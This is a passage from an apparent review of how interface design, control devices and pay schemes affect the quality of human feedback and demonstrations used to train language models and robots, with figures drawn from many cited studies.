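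Comparisons couldn't put the paintings on a common scale, because an expert's preference between two poor paintings looks the same in the data as a preference between two masterpieces. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as fixed points for the scores. This reduced the average difference between two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

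The two studies are hard to reconcile exactly because they differ in the material, the people and the number of comparisons. Comparisons look like the safer choice for a buyer who only needs to know which outputs are better and can afford enough of them. If the scores have to mean something on their own, the buyer needs some ratings.

### How much better?

A plain comparison also leaves out how strong the preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that without this information it can be impossible to pick the best language model. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others, so B wins two of the three comparisons. A developer who cares mainly about safety and one who cares mainly about style would record the same three choices, so no method that uses only the choices can pick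 the right model for both.

One study asked workers how much they would pay for the better reply in each of more than 25,000 pairs. Workers said this took about 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one test, people compared two models' replies to three prompts separately, then said which model they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices.

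The gains were smaller in ordinary training. On new pairs, the two methods picked the preferred reply about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each pair by the amount of money widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. When replies differed mainly in style, the model trained on amounts did worse, 55.6% against 66.7%. This trade-off is intended if the amounts measure importance, but nobody actually paid, and people may be careless with imaginary money.

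A slider between two options is a simpler way to ask about strength. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* by Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), people watched two videos of a robot serving a drink and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The slider runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers model the answer as

answer = round(ψ + ν, ε).

Here ψ is the person's true strength of preference, ν is random error with standard deviation σ, and ε is the step size. A step of 1 allows three answers (the left video, the right video or "about equal"), while a step of 0.1 allows 21.

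The researchers set σ to 0.1 in their main simulation. The rounding calculation then gives a total error of about 0.10 with the slider and 0.31 with three answers. After pilot trials with real people, they set σ to 0.35, which raises the two errors to 0.35 and 0.45. So the slider should still help people, but much less than it helps the simulated users.

The simulated robot learned more from the slider. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its estimate of the user's priorities after 20 well-chosen questions about driving scored 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice. In two experiments with 18 and 14 people, models learned from slider answers also predicted people's later answers better. But the participants found the three-way choice easier and no less expressive, and their ratings of the robot's final behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two. Wilde and colleagues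 suggest that a more complex task might reveal a difference.

Labels such as "much better" and "slightly better", used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, can also capture the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes DistQ, a method in which people first choose which of two comparisons is easier to judge and then answer only that one. This seems useful when many pairs are close, because workers skip the questions they are most likely to guess on.

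Finer answers are useful only if the training method uses the extra detail, so a buyer should check what the method accepts before paying workers for them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some early language-model projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a win or loss.

### Letting people say "equal" or "don't know"

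Some pairs have no better option, like the two equally bad grasps in Cui and colleagues' example. Workers who are forced to choose in such cases pick at random or habitually click on the left. "Equal" and "can't tell" should have separate buttons, because the robot can learn to give similar scores to two grasps that a worker judges equal, but it should learn nothing from an answer when the worker couldn't see the gripper.

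Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six forms of answer, all with an "I don't know" option. They recruited people on Prolific to guide a system towards better news summaries or better colours in a photograph. After checks on speed and on whether people's details matched, they analysed 360 of the 635 participants. Some participants rated one result at a time, while others compared two, rated several on separate sliders, or ranked several in one of three ways. In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties chose "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could use ties. They may have used it to mean "equal", which would make their "I don't know" answers harder to interpret.

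Rating one result at a time took more rounds than comparing two. Showing several results at once made each round longer than showing a pair, but didn't significantly increase the time per result. Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking in which people drag results into slots labelled from "Terrible" to "Excellent", so they can show ties and how far apart the results are. They write that it beat the other forms in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photographs, but for summaries its lead over the separate sliders and the other two rankings was not significant. Their ranking and comparison methods also discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, so the experiment can't show how much a system would gain by learning from ties.

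### Marking parts of an output

Someone may prefer one long answer to another and still dislike half of it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four people to highlight passages they liked or disliked in pairs of language-model answers, tick reasons, and then choose the better answer. After the researchers removed outliers, this typically took 455 seconds a pair, against 419 for the choice alone. The difference is only 9% because people had to read a difficult question and two long answers either way. When reading takes most of the time, a buyer can get much more detailed feedback at little extra cost.

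Agreement on the choice was moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. People didn't necessarily disagree about the faults, since nobody asked them to mark every one. One person might highlight an invented fact and another a clumsy sentence, and each might accept the other's complaint. The usual agreement scores are therefore a poor test of this kind of feedback. Showing people each other's marks and asking whether they are fair would be more informative.

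The researchers had a language model rewrite the passages marked as disliked, one by one, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Judges then compared its answers with those of a model trained on ordinary choices. The two models scored 1634 and 1465 on the Elo scale used in chess, which implies that people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Part of the gain may also come from the rewriting, since the marks alone would not have produced these training pairs.

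### Forms that are harder to fake

Workers can press buttons quickly without reading anything. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries (2011) studied how the design of a task affects cheating. They ran two tasks through Mechanical Turk and the labelling company CrowdFlower in 2010. In one, workers decided whether a web page was relevant to a search query. In the other, workers judged whether pages were suitable for children of different ages and filled in a short survey about guiding children's searches.

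Eickhoff and de Vries decided by hand who had cheated, using gold questions, agreement with other workers, completion times and a trick question about whether the page was in a foreign language. They counted 38% of workers on the relevance task as cheats, but 2% on the suitability task. Using gold questions to exclude workers reduced these figures to 29% and 1.5%. They conclude that tasks requiring more thought and creativity deter cheats. The two tasks also differed in subject, novelty and length, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the form of answer.

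Their other experiment is more convincing because workers made the same kind of judgment in every condition. When workers judged one page against ten queries, 29% of them cheated. The share fell to about 20% when they judged ten pages against one query, and to about 17% when both the query and the page changed each time. Interface designers usually avoid such switching because it slows people down, and it presumably slowed the honest workers here too. A buyer with trusted workers would do better to keep similar questions together.

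Admitting only workers from developed countries cut cheating by a further 71%, but the batch then took almost a week instead of several hours. Raising the required approval rate from 95% to 99% made hardly any difference. The researchers preferred to change the task, since barring workers from most of the world also shuts out many honest ones.

Free text can make cheating easier to spot. Eickhoff and de Vries found that cheats tended to leave text boxes blank or paste in the same words repeatedly, which software can detect. Cheating is harder to spot on a relevance task, where someone who marks every page as irrelevant will usually be right. Workers can now ask a language model to fill in the box, so a written comment is weaker evidence of effort than it was in 2010.

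### Warnings during the work

An interface can also prompt workers to recheck an answer while they still remember their reasons for it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LabelAId* on Project Sidewalk, a website where people explore street photographs and mark obstacles, missing pavements and the sloped kerbs that wheelchair users need. Their model uses clues such as the distance to the nearest junction and whether the person zoomed in to estimate whether each new label is wrong. If a mistake seems likely, the site shows a tip, and the person can keep the label, delete it or look at examples.

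Thirty-four people, mostly students and young adults, labelled the same eight routes, and half of these people were given the warnings. Those without warnings placed 2,091 labels, of which 1,347 (64%) were correct. Those with warnings placed 1,483, of which 1,318 (89%) were correct. The group with warnings therefore placed far fewer incorrect labels and almost as many correct ones.

Most of the improvement came from correcting one misunderstanding. The group without warnings placed 487 incorrect labels for sloped kerbs, against 23 in the other group. One participant said they had been marking driveways until they saw a screen of common mistakes. With these labels excluded, accuracy was 78% without warnings and 86% with them. The system issued only 172 warnings, far fewer than the errors it seems to have prevented, so people probably learned the rule. A pilot could also have found the problem,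 and a clearer instruction might have fixed much of it for everyone.

The warnings were unreliable for some kinds of label. About 88% of warnings about sloped kerbs were right, but only 36% of those about obstacles and 38% of those about damaged surfaces. Participants rejected most of the warnings about obstacles and damaged surfaces, which suggests they were thinking about the warnings rather than simply obeying them. Eight of the 17 people in the group felt an AI was observing them, and Li and colleagues suspect this also made them more careful.

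The paper reports that the warnings did not slow people down, because the difference in time was not statistically significant. But the group with warnings took 22% longer on average, and 34 people are too few to rule out a real delay. A delay would matter more for crowdworkers than for these participants, who earned $30 an hour and lost no pay by stopping to read. At a piece rate, every warning costs the worker money, and the quickest way to dismiss it is to click "Yes, I am sure".

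## Collecting live feedback and demonstrations through a control device

A teacher who reacts while a robot is moving has to keep up with it, whereas a person rating a finished reply can take as long as they like. By the time the teacher presses a button, the robot may be doing something else. When someone teaches by remote control, the device limits which movements they can make and how soon they see the result.

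### Matching a button press to an action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed TAMER, a method for learning from button presses. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval or another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict how much approval each possible action would get in its current situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

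If the agent acts every few seconds, each button press clearly refers to the latest action, but if it acts several times a second, the press could refer to any of the last few. TAMER therefore divides the credit among recent actions, giving each a share equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

Suppose a robot makes two moves a second, and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1 second. The robot reaches for a tin, grips it and lifts it. The trainer presses the approval key 0.3 seconds after the lift begins.

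| Move | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the 0.2–1 second window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% |
| Grip | 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% |
| Lift | 0.3 to 0 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5% |

The agent then averages its predictions for the three moves, weighted by these shares, and subtracts the average from the value of the press to get an error. It adds to each prediction the product of this error, the move's share and a step size. If every prediction starts at zero, the press is worth 1 and the step size is 0.2, the predictions rise to 0.125 for the grip, 0.05 for the reach and 0.025 for the lift.

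If the trainer meant only the grip, the reach and the lift have been wrongly credited too. These errors tend to cancel over many presses if the moves also occur in other combinations. If the robot always reaches, grips and lifts in that order and the trainer always presses at the same point, more presses won't help identify which move the trainer meant. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

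Knox and Stone tested the rule on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which spreads each press over three or four actions. Nineteen people trained cars, and over 20 attempts these cars did better on average than cars that learned from a programmed score. Cars with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat worse than the better of the two versions that learned from a programmed score. Knox and Stone didn't compare the rule with a version of TAMER that credited only the latest action, so the experiment doesn't show how much the spreading helped.

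### What the teacher means by a press

TAMER treats a press as feedback on something the agent has already done. Thomaz and Breazeal had found in 2006, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, that people don't always use rewards this way. Their participants taught a virtual robot to bake a cake, using a mouse to reward or punish it. They used rewards to judge past actions but also to guide future ones, for example by rewarding an object they wanted the robot to pick up next. A system that treats every reward as feedback on the past would credit that reward to whatever the robot had just done.

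Thomaz and Breazeal then gave people a separate way to direct the robot's attention, and in a second study the robot learned significantly better on several measures. This supports Cui and colleagues' claim about interfaces better than the radio-button study they cited, because the teachers in the first study knew what they wanted to tell the robot but had only one button for two different messages.

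The meaning of a press also depends on how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a yellow square without crossing any green ones. After each step, workers moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The dog took the same route on its first two walks. On the third, it always took a safe but roundabout route. The table gives the median feedback for the first step of that third walk.

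| Route on the first two walks | Median feedback on the third | Feedback if people judge only improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | +24 | Positive |
| The same roundabout route | −23.5 | Zero |
| The shortest safe route | −18 | Negative |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others punished. TAMER cannot represent this difference because it learns one level of approval for each action in each situation.

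MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH that treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Their model of feedback is the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. COACH uses the trainer's feedback f in place of A and changes the agent's parameters θ by

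α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a step size and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the action. Praise makes a recent action more likely and punishment makes it less likely.

The dog experiment fits this model only partly. A dog that always takes the roundabout route is doing no better or worse than usual, so the model predicts feedback of zero, but people punished it. They seem to have compared the dog's route with the best route as well as with its past behavior.

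On a real robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, COACH applied each button press to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing credit, to the actions before it. The credit halved about every 0.45 seconds for an ordinary press but took nearly four minutes to halve for a special +4 press, which let the trainer reward almost everything the robot had done in a short session.

COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three of them. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. After a rapid burst of rewards for staying still, one further reward made the robot move, because a single press was worth less than the burst and so lowered TAMER's prediction of the reward for staying still. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so. But the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew how COACH worked, so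 the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

The delay setting doesn't carry over from one system to another either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a delay of just over one second worked for its task and trainers. The trainers may not have been slower, though, because the agent acted about once a second, which made one second the shortest nonzero delay it could use. The delay would be easy to measure in a pilot by asking trainers to press a key whenever the robot does something obvious.

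### Keeping up with several streams

Researchers often test interactive learning with simulated teachers who always answer correctly. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, compared such teachers with 18 unpaid volunteers who taught a system to tell cats from dogs. The volunteers saw one, three, six or nine pictures at a time, for four seconds according to the paper or three according to their instructions. In either case, they had less than half a second per picture when shown nine.

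With one or three pictures, the systems learned about as well from the volunteers as from the simulated teachers. With six, the systems taught by volunteers started worse but caught up towards the end. With nine, they stayed behind, a gap that a developer using only simulated teachers would have missed.

The interface probably made the errors worse. Once the system had learned a little, it selected a label for each picture, and the volunteer only had to correct the wrong ones. If the volunteer ran out of time, the software recorded the system's guess as a human label. Some of the system's mistakes therefore entered its own training data as systematic errors. If the software also recorded whether the volunteer had checked each picture, a developer could at least leave out the unchecked ones.

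Another version displayed only the pictures the system was unsure about, on average 62% of all the pictures. This helped when there were six or nine pictures, and the system guessed correctly more often for the hidden pictures (85%) than for the visible ones (64%). However, the volunteers tried this version second at every level, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

### Limits of control devices

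Someone who demonstrates a task chooses the robot's actions, so the system doesn't have to guess which action they meant. But teachers usually can't see what the robot has learned from a demonstration. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had people teach an agent to sort objects into bins. When the agent indicated where it predicted each object would go, people could choose more useful examples, and the agent learned more accurately. A real robot indicated its prediction by looking at a bin, and the effects were stronger when people knew what the look meant. Some people who didn't know took it for a simple acknowledgement.

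Teachers also depend on the device they use to control the robot. A gripper can move along three axes and turn around three, which gives it six degrees of freedom. Opening and closing it adds a seventh control. The table describes the common devices and draws partly on *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026).

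| Device | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Each key moves or turns the gripper in one direction | Fixed steps or speeds, and awkward diagonal movements |
| SpaceMouse, a small six-way joystick | The operator sets the gripper's direction and speed | Good for fine adjustments but awkward for long movements |
| Phone or virtual reality (VR) controller | The gripper follows the operator's hand | Large rotations may require resetting the hand, and the operator usually can't feel contact |
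| Handheld or worn gripper | The operator does the task without a robot | The robot may be unable to copy the movement |
| Guiding the arm by hand | The operator moves the robot's own joints | Tiring, and the recording may omit force |

A coarse control device affects the demonstrations it records. An operator who has to move a gripper 30 cm forward and then 40 cm to the left moves it 70 cm, though the direct path is 50 cm. If each key press moves the gripper 1 cm, the operator may also have to stop up to half a centimetre from the target along each axis.

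Delay has a similar effect. An arm moving at 10 cm a second travels 2 cm during a delay of 200 milliseconds, so the operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened. In a simulation by the Maniformer team, people took about 13 seconds on average to reach a 2 cm target. Adding a delay of 200 milliseconds doubled this to 26 seconds, and adding 800 milliseconds raised it to 62 seconds. There were only ten trials per condition, but the differences are large. The software's processing time is a poor guide to the delay, because some filters that smooth the operator's movements run in under 0.01 milliseconds but make the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds.

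Operators also lose time when one controller has to move several parts of the robot in turn. In the same study, picking an item off the floor and putting it on a table took a median of 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers moved everything, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and the operator's headset steered the base and head. But the team reports that people used VR for an average of only 19 minutes before feeling discomfort, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen. The VR average excludes sessions of three and eight minutes as outliers, and including them would lower it to about 16 minutes.

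RoboTurk, a 2018 project by Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, let remote workers control a simulated robot arm by moving an iPhone. Workers finished tasks in about the same time as with a VR controller. Slow connections did not substantially reduce their ability to complete demonstrations. This is compatible with the Maniformer results, since an operator with a long delay can still succeed by waiting and correcting more. *TeleDex* (2026) reports that people produced successful demonstrations faster with a phone than with a keyboard or SpaceMouse. They had all used a keyboard and SpaceMouse before but had never used a similar phone system, so familiarity can't explain the difference.

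Speed and success don't fully measure a demonstration's quality. In the 2021 robomimic study, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues collected demonstrations from operators of different skill. Robots generally learned better from the more skilled operators, even though the less skilled ones had also completed the task. Operators can improve quickly with practice, as six on the Maniformer team did when they went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) points out that most quality checks filter demonstrations after collection, when it is too late to help the operator improve.

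### From the device to the trained robot

Yuchen Cui, first author of the 2021 survey, later tested directly with Li and Sadigh how the teaching method affects what a robot learns. For each of three tasks, one person recorded 100 demonstrations by guiding the arm, 100 with a VR controller and 100 with a SpaceMouse. The person had practised equally with all three methods. The researchers trained the same kind of policy, the rule by which a robot chooses its movements, on each set of demonstrations and tested each policy 20 times.

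Guiding the arm produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. The recordings were more consistent, with the robot making similar movements from similar positions. But guiding did poorly on the third task, pressing the pump of a hand sanitizer, where the recording contained the arm's position but not how hard the person pushed. A gripper resting on a pump and one pressing hard against it can be in almost the same place, so a robot that only returns to that place may not press hard enough. Li and colleagues added a correction that made the replayed demonstration work but also made the movements jerky.

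Twelve students also tried the devices. Most preferred guiding the arm by hand for a single task but would choose remote control for a large collection, because guiding is hard physical work. Li and colleagues therefore tried mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations with more from the VR controller. On the glass task, the robot succeeded 75% of the time with 100 mixed demonstrations and 70% with 100 hand-guided ones. This is a difference of one success in 20 attempts, so the mixture's main advantage is that it takes less effort.

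Helping the operator during the demonstration can matter even more. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared ordinary remote control with control shared between the operator and software, on the task of fitting one gear against another. With equal numbers of successful demonstrations, the policy trained on assisted ones gripped the gear in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in nine, while the policy trained on unassisted ones gripped it six times and never inserted it. The assisted recordings include the software's skill as well as the operator's, so this comparison shows the value of cleaner movements but not of a better handset.

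A smooth demonstration can also lack information. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's initial view and recorded demonstrations in which the operator picked it up with the nearer arm. They tested each resulting policy 30 times.

| Demonstration | Robot chose the nearer arm | Robot picked up and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Operator could see the block directly | 50% | 33% |
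| Operator saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Operator made the robot look for the block first | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases, the operator chose the correct arm for a reason that wasn't in the recording, so the robot could only guess. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped.

The team also found that policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations with detours, but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. This may be because jerks vary more from one demonstration to the next and partly average out. Together with the separate finding that delay slows operators down, this result makes it plausible that a slow connection produces a worse robot, but a direct test would require training one policy on demonstrations recorded with delay and another on demonstrations recorded without it.

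Errors in recorded joint positions can hurt a robot's performance even when they average to zero across the dataset, because the robot has to connect each position with the right movement. The team shifted the positions by a fixed amount within each group of demonstrations, with the positive and negative shifts adding up to zero. The robot then succeeded at the precise part of a test-tube task 20% of the time, compared with 63% with accurate readings. But when a quarter of the demonstrations were accurate and the rest were shifted in the same direction, it succeeded 67% of the time, so a buyer may not have to throw away all badly calibrated recordings.

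### Paying people to film their chores

Tao and colleagues built a hand-worn gripper that lets people give demonstrations without using the robot. Its fingers and camera are placed like the robot's. Policies trained on these demonstrations completed 82.0% of the work on three tasks, while policies trained on remote-control demonstrations completed 78.7% on three others. Because the tasks differed, the figures don't show which method is better.

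Ordinary video is even cheaper. Christopher (2026) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Showing robots the ropes, step by step* that hundreds of people in the city were strapping cameras to their heads and hands while they cooked and cleaned. The Star also ran the report, as *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026). One man earned $80 for two hours of footage, in clips of 2 to 15 minutes, and described each action aloud as he worked. Another company, Micro1, expects at least ten hours of video a week, according to KEYT.

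Paying by length of footage removes the main reason people hurry under a piece rate, but it could encourage them to work slowly. Rejected clips also reduce earnings, so someone who films for three hours and has two accepted earns about $27 an hour instead of $40. One couple lost payment for a cooking video because steam blocked the view, and they have avoided steamy dishes since. If enough people do the same, then even if companies buy a lot of footage, robots will have few chances to learn what a steaming pan looks like.

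The camera can also change how people move. In a Wired article quoted by Longreads, Reece Rogers described hunching over a cucumber so that the phone on his forehead could see all ten fingers. A robot might learn to cut from this video, but the video would be a poor guide to how people normally stand.

Buyers also disagree about what to film. Instawork, the recruitment firm that paid the $80, asks for scripted movements, while Sunain, a data company, wants people to switch between tasks as they normally would, for example by leaving the stove to turn off a tap. Sunain's co-founder argues that robots will need to do this too, which is reasonable but is not a test result. The Star's version of the report mentions 100,000 hours of robotics footage at Scale AI but gives no figures on how well robots learn from it.

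## Setting the pay: how payment per task affects care

Unlike people who film their chores by the hour, crowdworkers on a piece rate can gain by hurrying, and a simple formula shows how much. If p is the piece rate, a is the chance that the buyer accepts a label and t is the number of seconds it takes, a worker's hourly earnings are

3,600 × p × a / t.

Hsueh and colleagues' workers took 40 seconds a label. At four cents each, they would earn $3.60 an hour if the buyer accepted every label. Rejecting bad labels makes rushing less profitable, but perhaps not by enough to prevent it. The table gives an invented example.

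| | Careful worker | Rushed worker |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per label | 40 | 10 |
| Labels per hour | 90 | 360 |
| Share accepted | 95% | 50% |
| Hourly earnings at four cents a label | $3.42 | $7.20 |

The rushed worker earns more than twice as much per hour, even though the buyer rejects half the labels. Careful work takes four times as long, so it pays better only if the buyer is more than four times as likely to accept it. Here, the buyer would have to reject more than 76% of the rushed labels.

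### What a rejection costs later

Rejections can also keep a worker from getting future jobs, because many Mechanical Turk buyers admitted only people with a high approval rate. Suppose the rushed worker has already done 1,000 tasks, and buyers approved 990 of them. After 15 minutes of rushing, the worker's approval rate drops below 95%, and after an hour it is 86%. If other buyers then approve 99% of the worker's answers, the worker needs about 3,050 more tasks to get back to 95%, which takes 34 hours at 40 seconds per task.

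*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports median pay of $4.14 an hour for tasks open only to people with a certain number of approved tasks, and $2.54 across the platform. At a difference of $1.60 an hour, the loss over those 34 hours is roughly $54, while the hour of rushing gained only $3.78. The real loss could be smaller, because the restricted tasks may pay more for being harder and because the restriction is based on the number of approved tasks rather than the approval rate.

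The threat works only if workers expect buyers to check. It also weakens as workers gain experience, because someone with 20,000 past tasks and the same 99% approval rate could rush for almost five hours before dropping below 95%.

In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, the amount of pay affected how satisfied Mechanical Turk workers were and whether they dropped out, but not how well they performed. The researchers attribute this to workers' fear of having their work rejected, which gave even badly paid workers a reason to do a good job.

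### Does higher pay buy better work?

In 2009, Mason and Watts tested this by paying people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. According to a Penn Gazette report of a talk by Watts, the cameras had taken the pictures two seconds apart, and he said slow traffic made the task quite difficult. Mason and Watts randomly assigned workers to one, five or ten cents a task, as Vaughan explains in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a survey of crowdsourcing research. They advertised every task at one cent and paid the rest as a bonus, so the higher rates couldn't attract a different group of people. The Penn Gazette says the bonus was for accuracy, but in Vaughan's more detailed account it simply topped up the rate.

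Workers on higher rates did more tasks, but no more accurately. Afterwards, Mason and Watts asked the workers what the task should have paid. Those paid one cent said five cents on average, those paid five said eight, and those paid ten said 13. Mason and Watts suggest that people judge fair pay by what a buyer offers them, so better-paid workers don't feel better treated and have no extra motivation. The answers fit this only partly, because the three or four cents more that each group wanted on average would have multiplied the lowest pay by five but raised the highest by only 30%.

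*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* lends the idea some support. The size of a bonus for quality made no difference by itself, but workers did better when the bonus rose between two tasks and worse when it fell.

The earnings formula offers a simpler explanation. In the invented example, doubling the piece rate raises hourly earnings to $6.84 for careful workers and $14.40 for those who rush. Rushing still pays about twice as much, so a higher piece rate gives workers no new reason to be careful unless they fear losing a good buyer.

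In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the amount of pay again made no difference to quality, which depended more on how much people enjoyed such puzzles. But Mason and Watts found that a quota scheme, which pays workers only when they finish a whole bundle of tasks, produced better work for less money than a piece rate.

Unlike the people sorting traffic pictures, the Indian workers in the experiment by Aker and colleagues answered maths and general-knowledge questions better when they were paid more, and this difference needs an explanation.

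Vaughan proposes that higher pay helps mainly when extra time or effort improves the answer. That fits the questions Aker and colleagues used, since a worker can recheck a sum or look up a president. It doesn't explain the results for word puzzles, where effort also helps. Vaughan also suggests that some experiments paid too little for the differences in pay to matter. One offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for up to half an hour's work, so even its best-paid workers might earn only $1 an hour. Aker and colleagues paid about $4 to $10 an hour.

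Different people may also have taken the better-paid jobs. Mason and Watts designed their experiment to prevent this, but Aker and colleagues ran each pay level separately. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation*, a review, cites research in which higher pay attracted more qualified workers, but also some cheats. The difference in workers seems likely to explain at least part of the gain. The buyer would still benefit, but raising the pay of workers who have already started wouldn't reproduce that part.

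In *Motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues compared how hard people in six countries worked for money and for psychological motives, such as competing with others or helping them. Money had a bigger advantage in the US and the UK than in India. This complicates the idea that $10 motivates people more in India because it is worth more there. But the study compared money with other motives, so it doesn't rule out a large effect of raising pay from $4 to $10.

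Most studies agree with Mason and Watts, according to *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021). But an average can hide differences between workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a finding that financial incentives improved the work of moderately engaged people but had little effect on those who were very engaged or hardly engaged.

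Workers say that both low and very high pay can lead to rushing. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one worker said that people probably rush through underpaid tasks to reach a decent hourly rate. Another, in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), said that extremely high pay also causes rushing, because everyone wants to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take them all. A buyer can prevent this second kind of rushing by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each worker. *Crowd IQ* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers an IQ test and also found that performance did not simply rise with pay.

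### Looking for planets under three pay schemes

Planet Hunters is a website where volunteers look for planets around other stars. They examine graphs of a star's brightness, recorded by the Kepler space telescope, and draw a box around any dip that a passing planet might have caused. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave some of the same graphs to Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned each worker to be paid per graph, per dip marked or per minute. Pay never depended on accuracy, which the researchers could measure because 250 of the 1,000 graphs contained simulated dips in known places.

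The researchers aimed to pay about $4.80 an hour under each scheme, and set the piece rates based on the volunteers' speed and number of marks. In a pilot, the paid workers were faster than the volunteers, so those paid per graph made $8.06 an hour. Those paid per mark also drew many more boxes and made $10.99. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 356 new workers and cut both piece rates.

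| | Volunteers | 1.97 cents per mark | 3.31 cents per graph | 8 cents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings | None | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 50 | 28 | 21 | 35 |
| Marks per graph | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 65.6% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Share of dips found | 51.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% |
| Median length of session | Not comparable | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |

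Each piece rate encouraged a different kind of error. Workers paid per mark saw too many planets, and workers paid per graph missed too many, especially the faintest. Mao and colleagues suspect that people paid per mark may "see" more dips without meaning to cheat. Both kinds of error are partly systematic, so hiring more people on the same terms wouldn't necessarily remove them.

Workers paid per minute marked graphs most accurately and spent over 60% longer on each one than workers paid per graph. At 35 seconds, a graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than the 3.31 cents paid under the rate per graph. Compared with payment per graph, payment per minute raised the share of correct marks by about five percentage points and the share of dips found by about four.

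The volunteers found the most dips overall, and their accuracy fell less on the harder graphs. On the easiest graphs, though, a smaller share of their marks was correct than for workers paid per graph or per minute. This comparison is rougher than the one between pay schemes because the volunteers included keen amateur astronomers and used a different interface. Their 50 seconds may also include time spent on extra questions.

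The paid workers were more careful than the earnings formula predicts. The software required only five seconds per graph, so someone paid per graph could have earned about $24 an hour by clicking through to the limit of 200 graphs. On average, they spent 21 seconds per graph and earned $5.58 an hour. When the researchers asked workers why they had stopped, many said they were unsure of the quality of their work, and very few mentioned reaching an earnings target. Some feared a rejection that would lower their approval rate, while others didn't want to submit bad data. A buyer on a platform without a shared approval record would have to rely more on workers' conscience.

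### Time limits and unpaid hours in AI training

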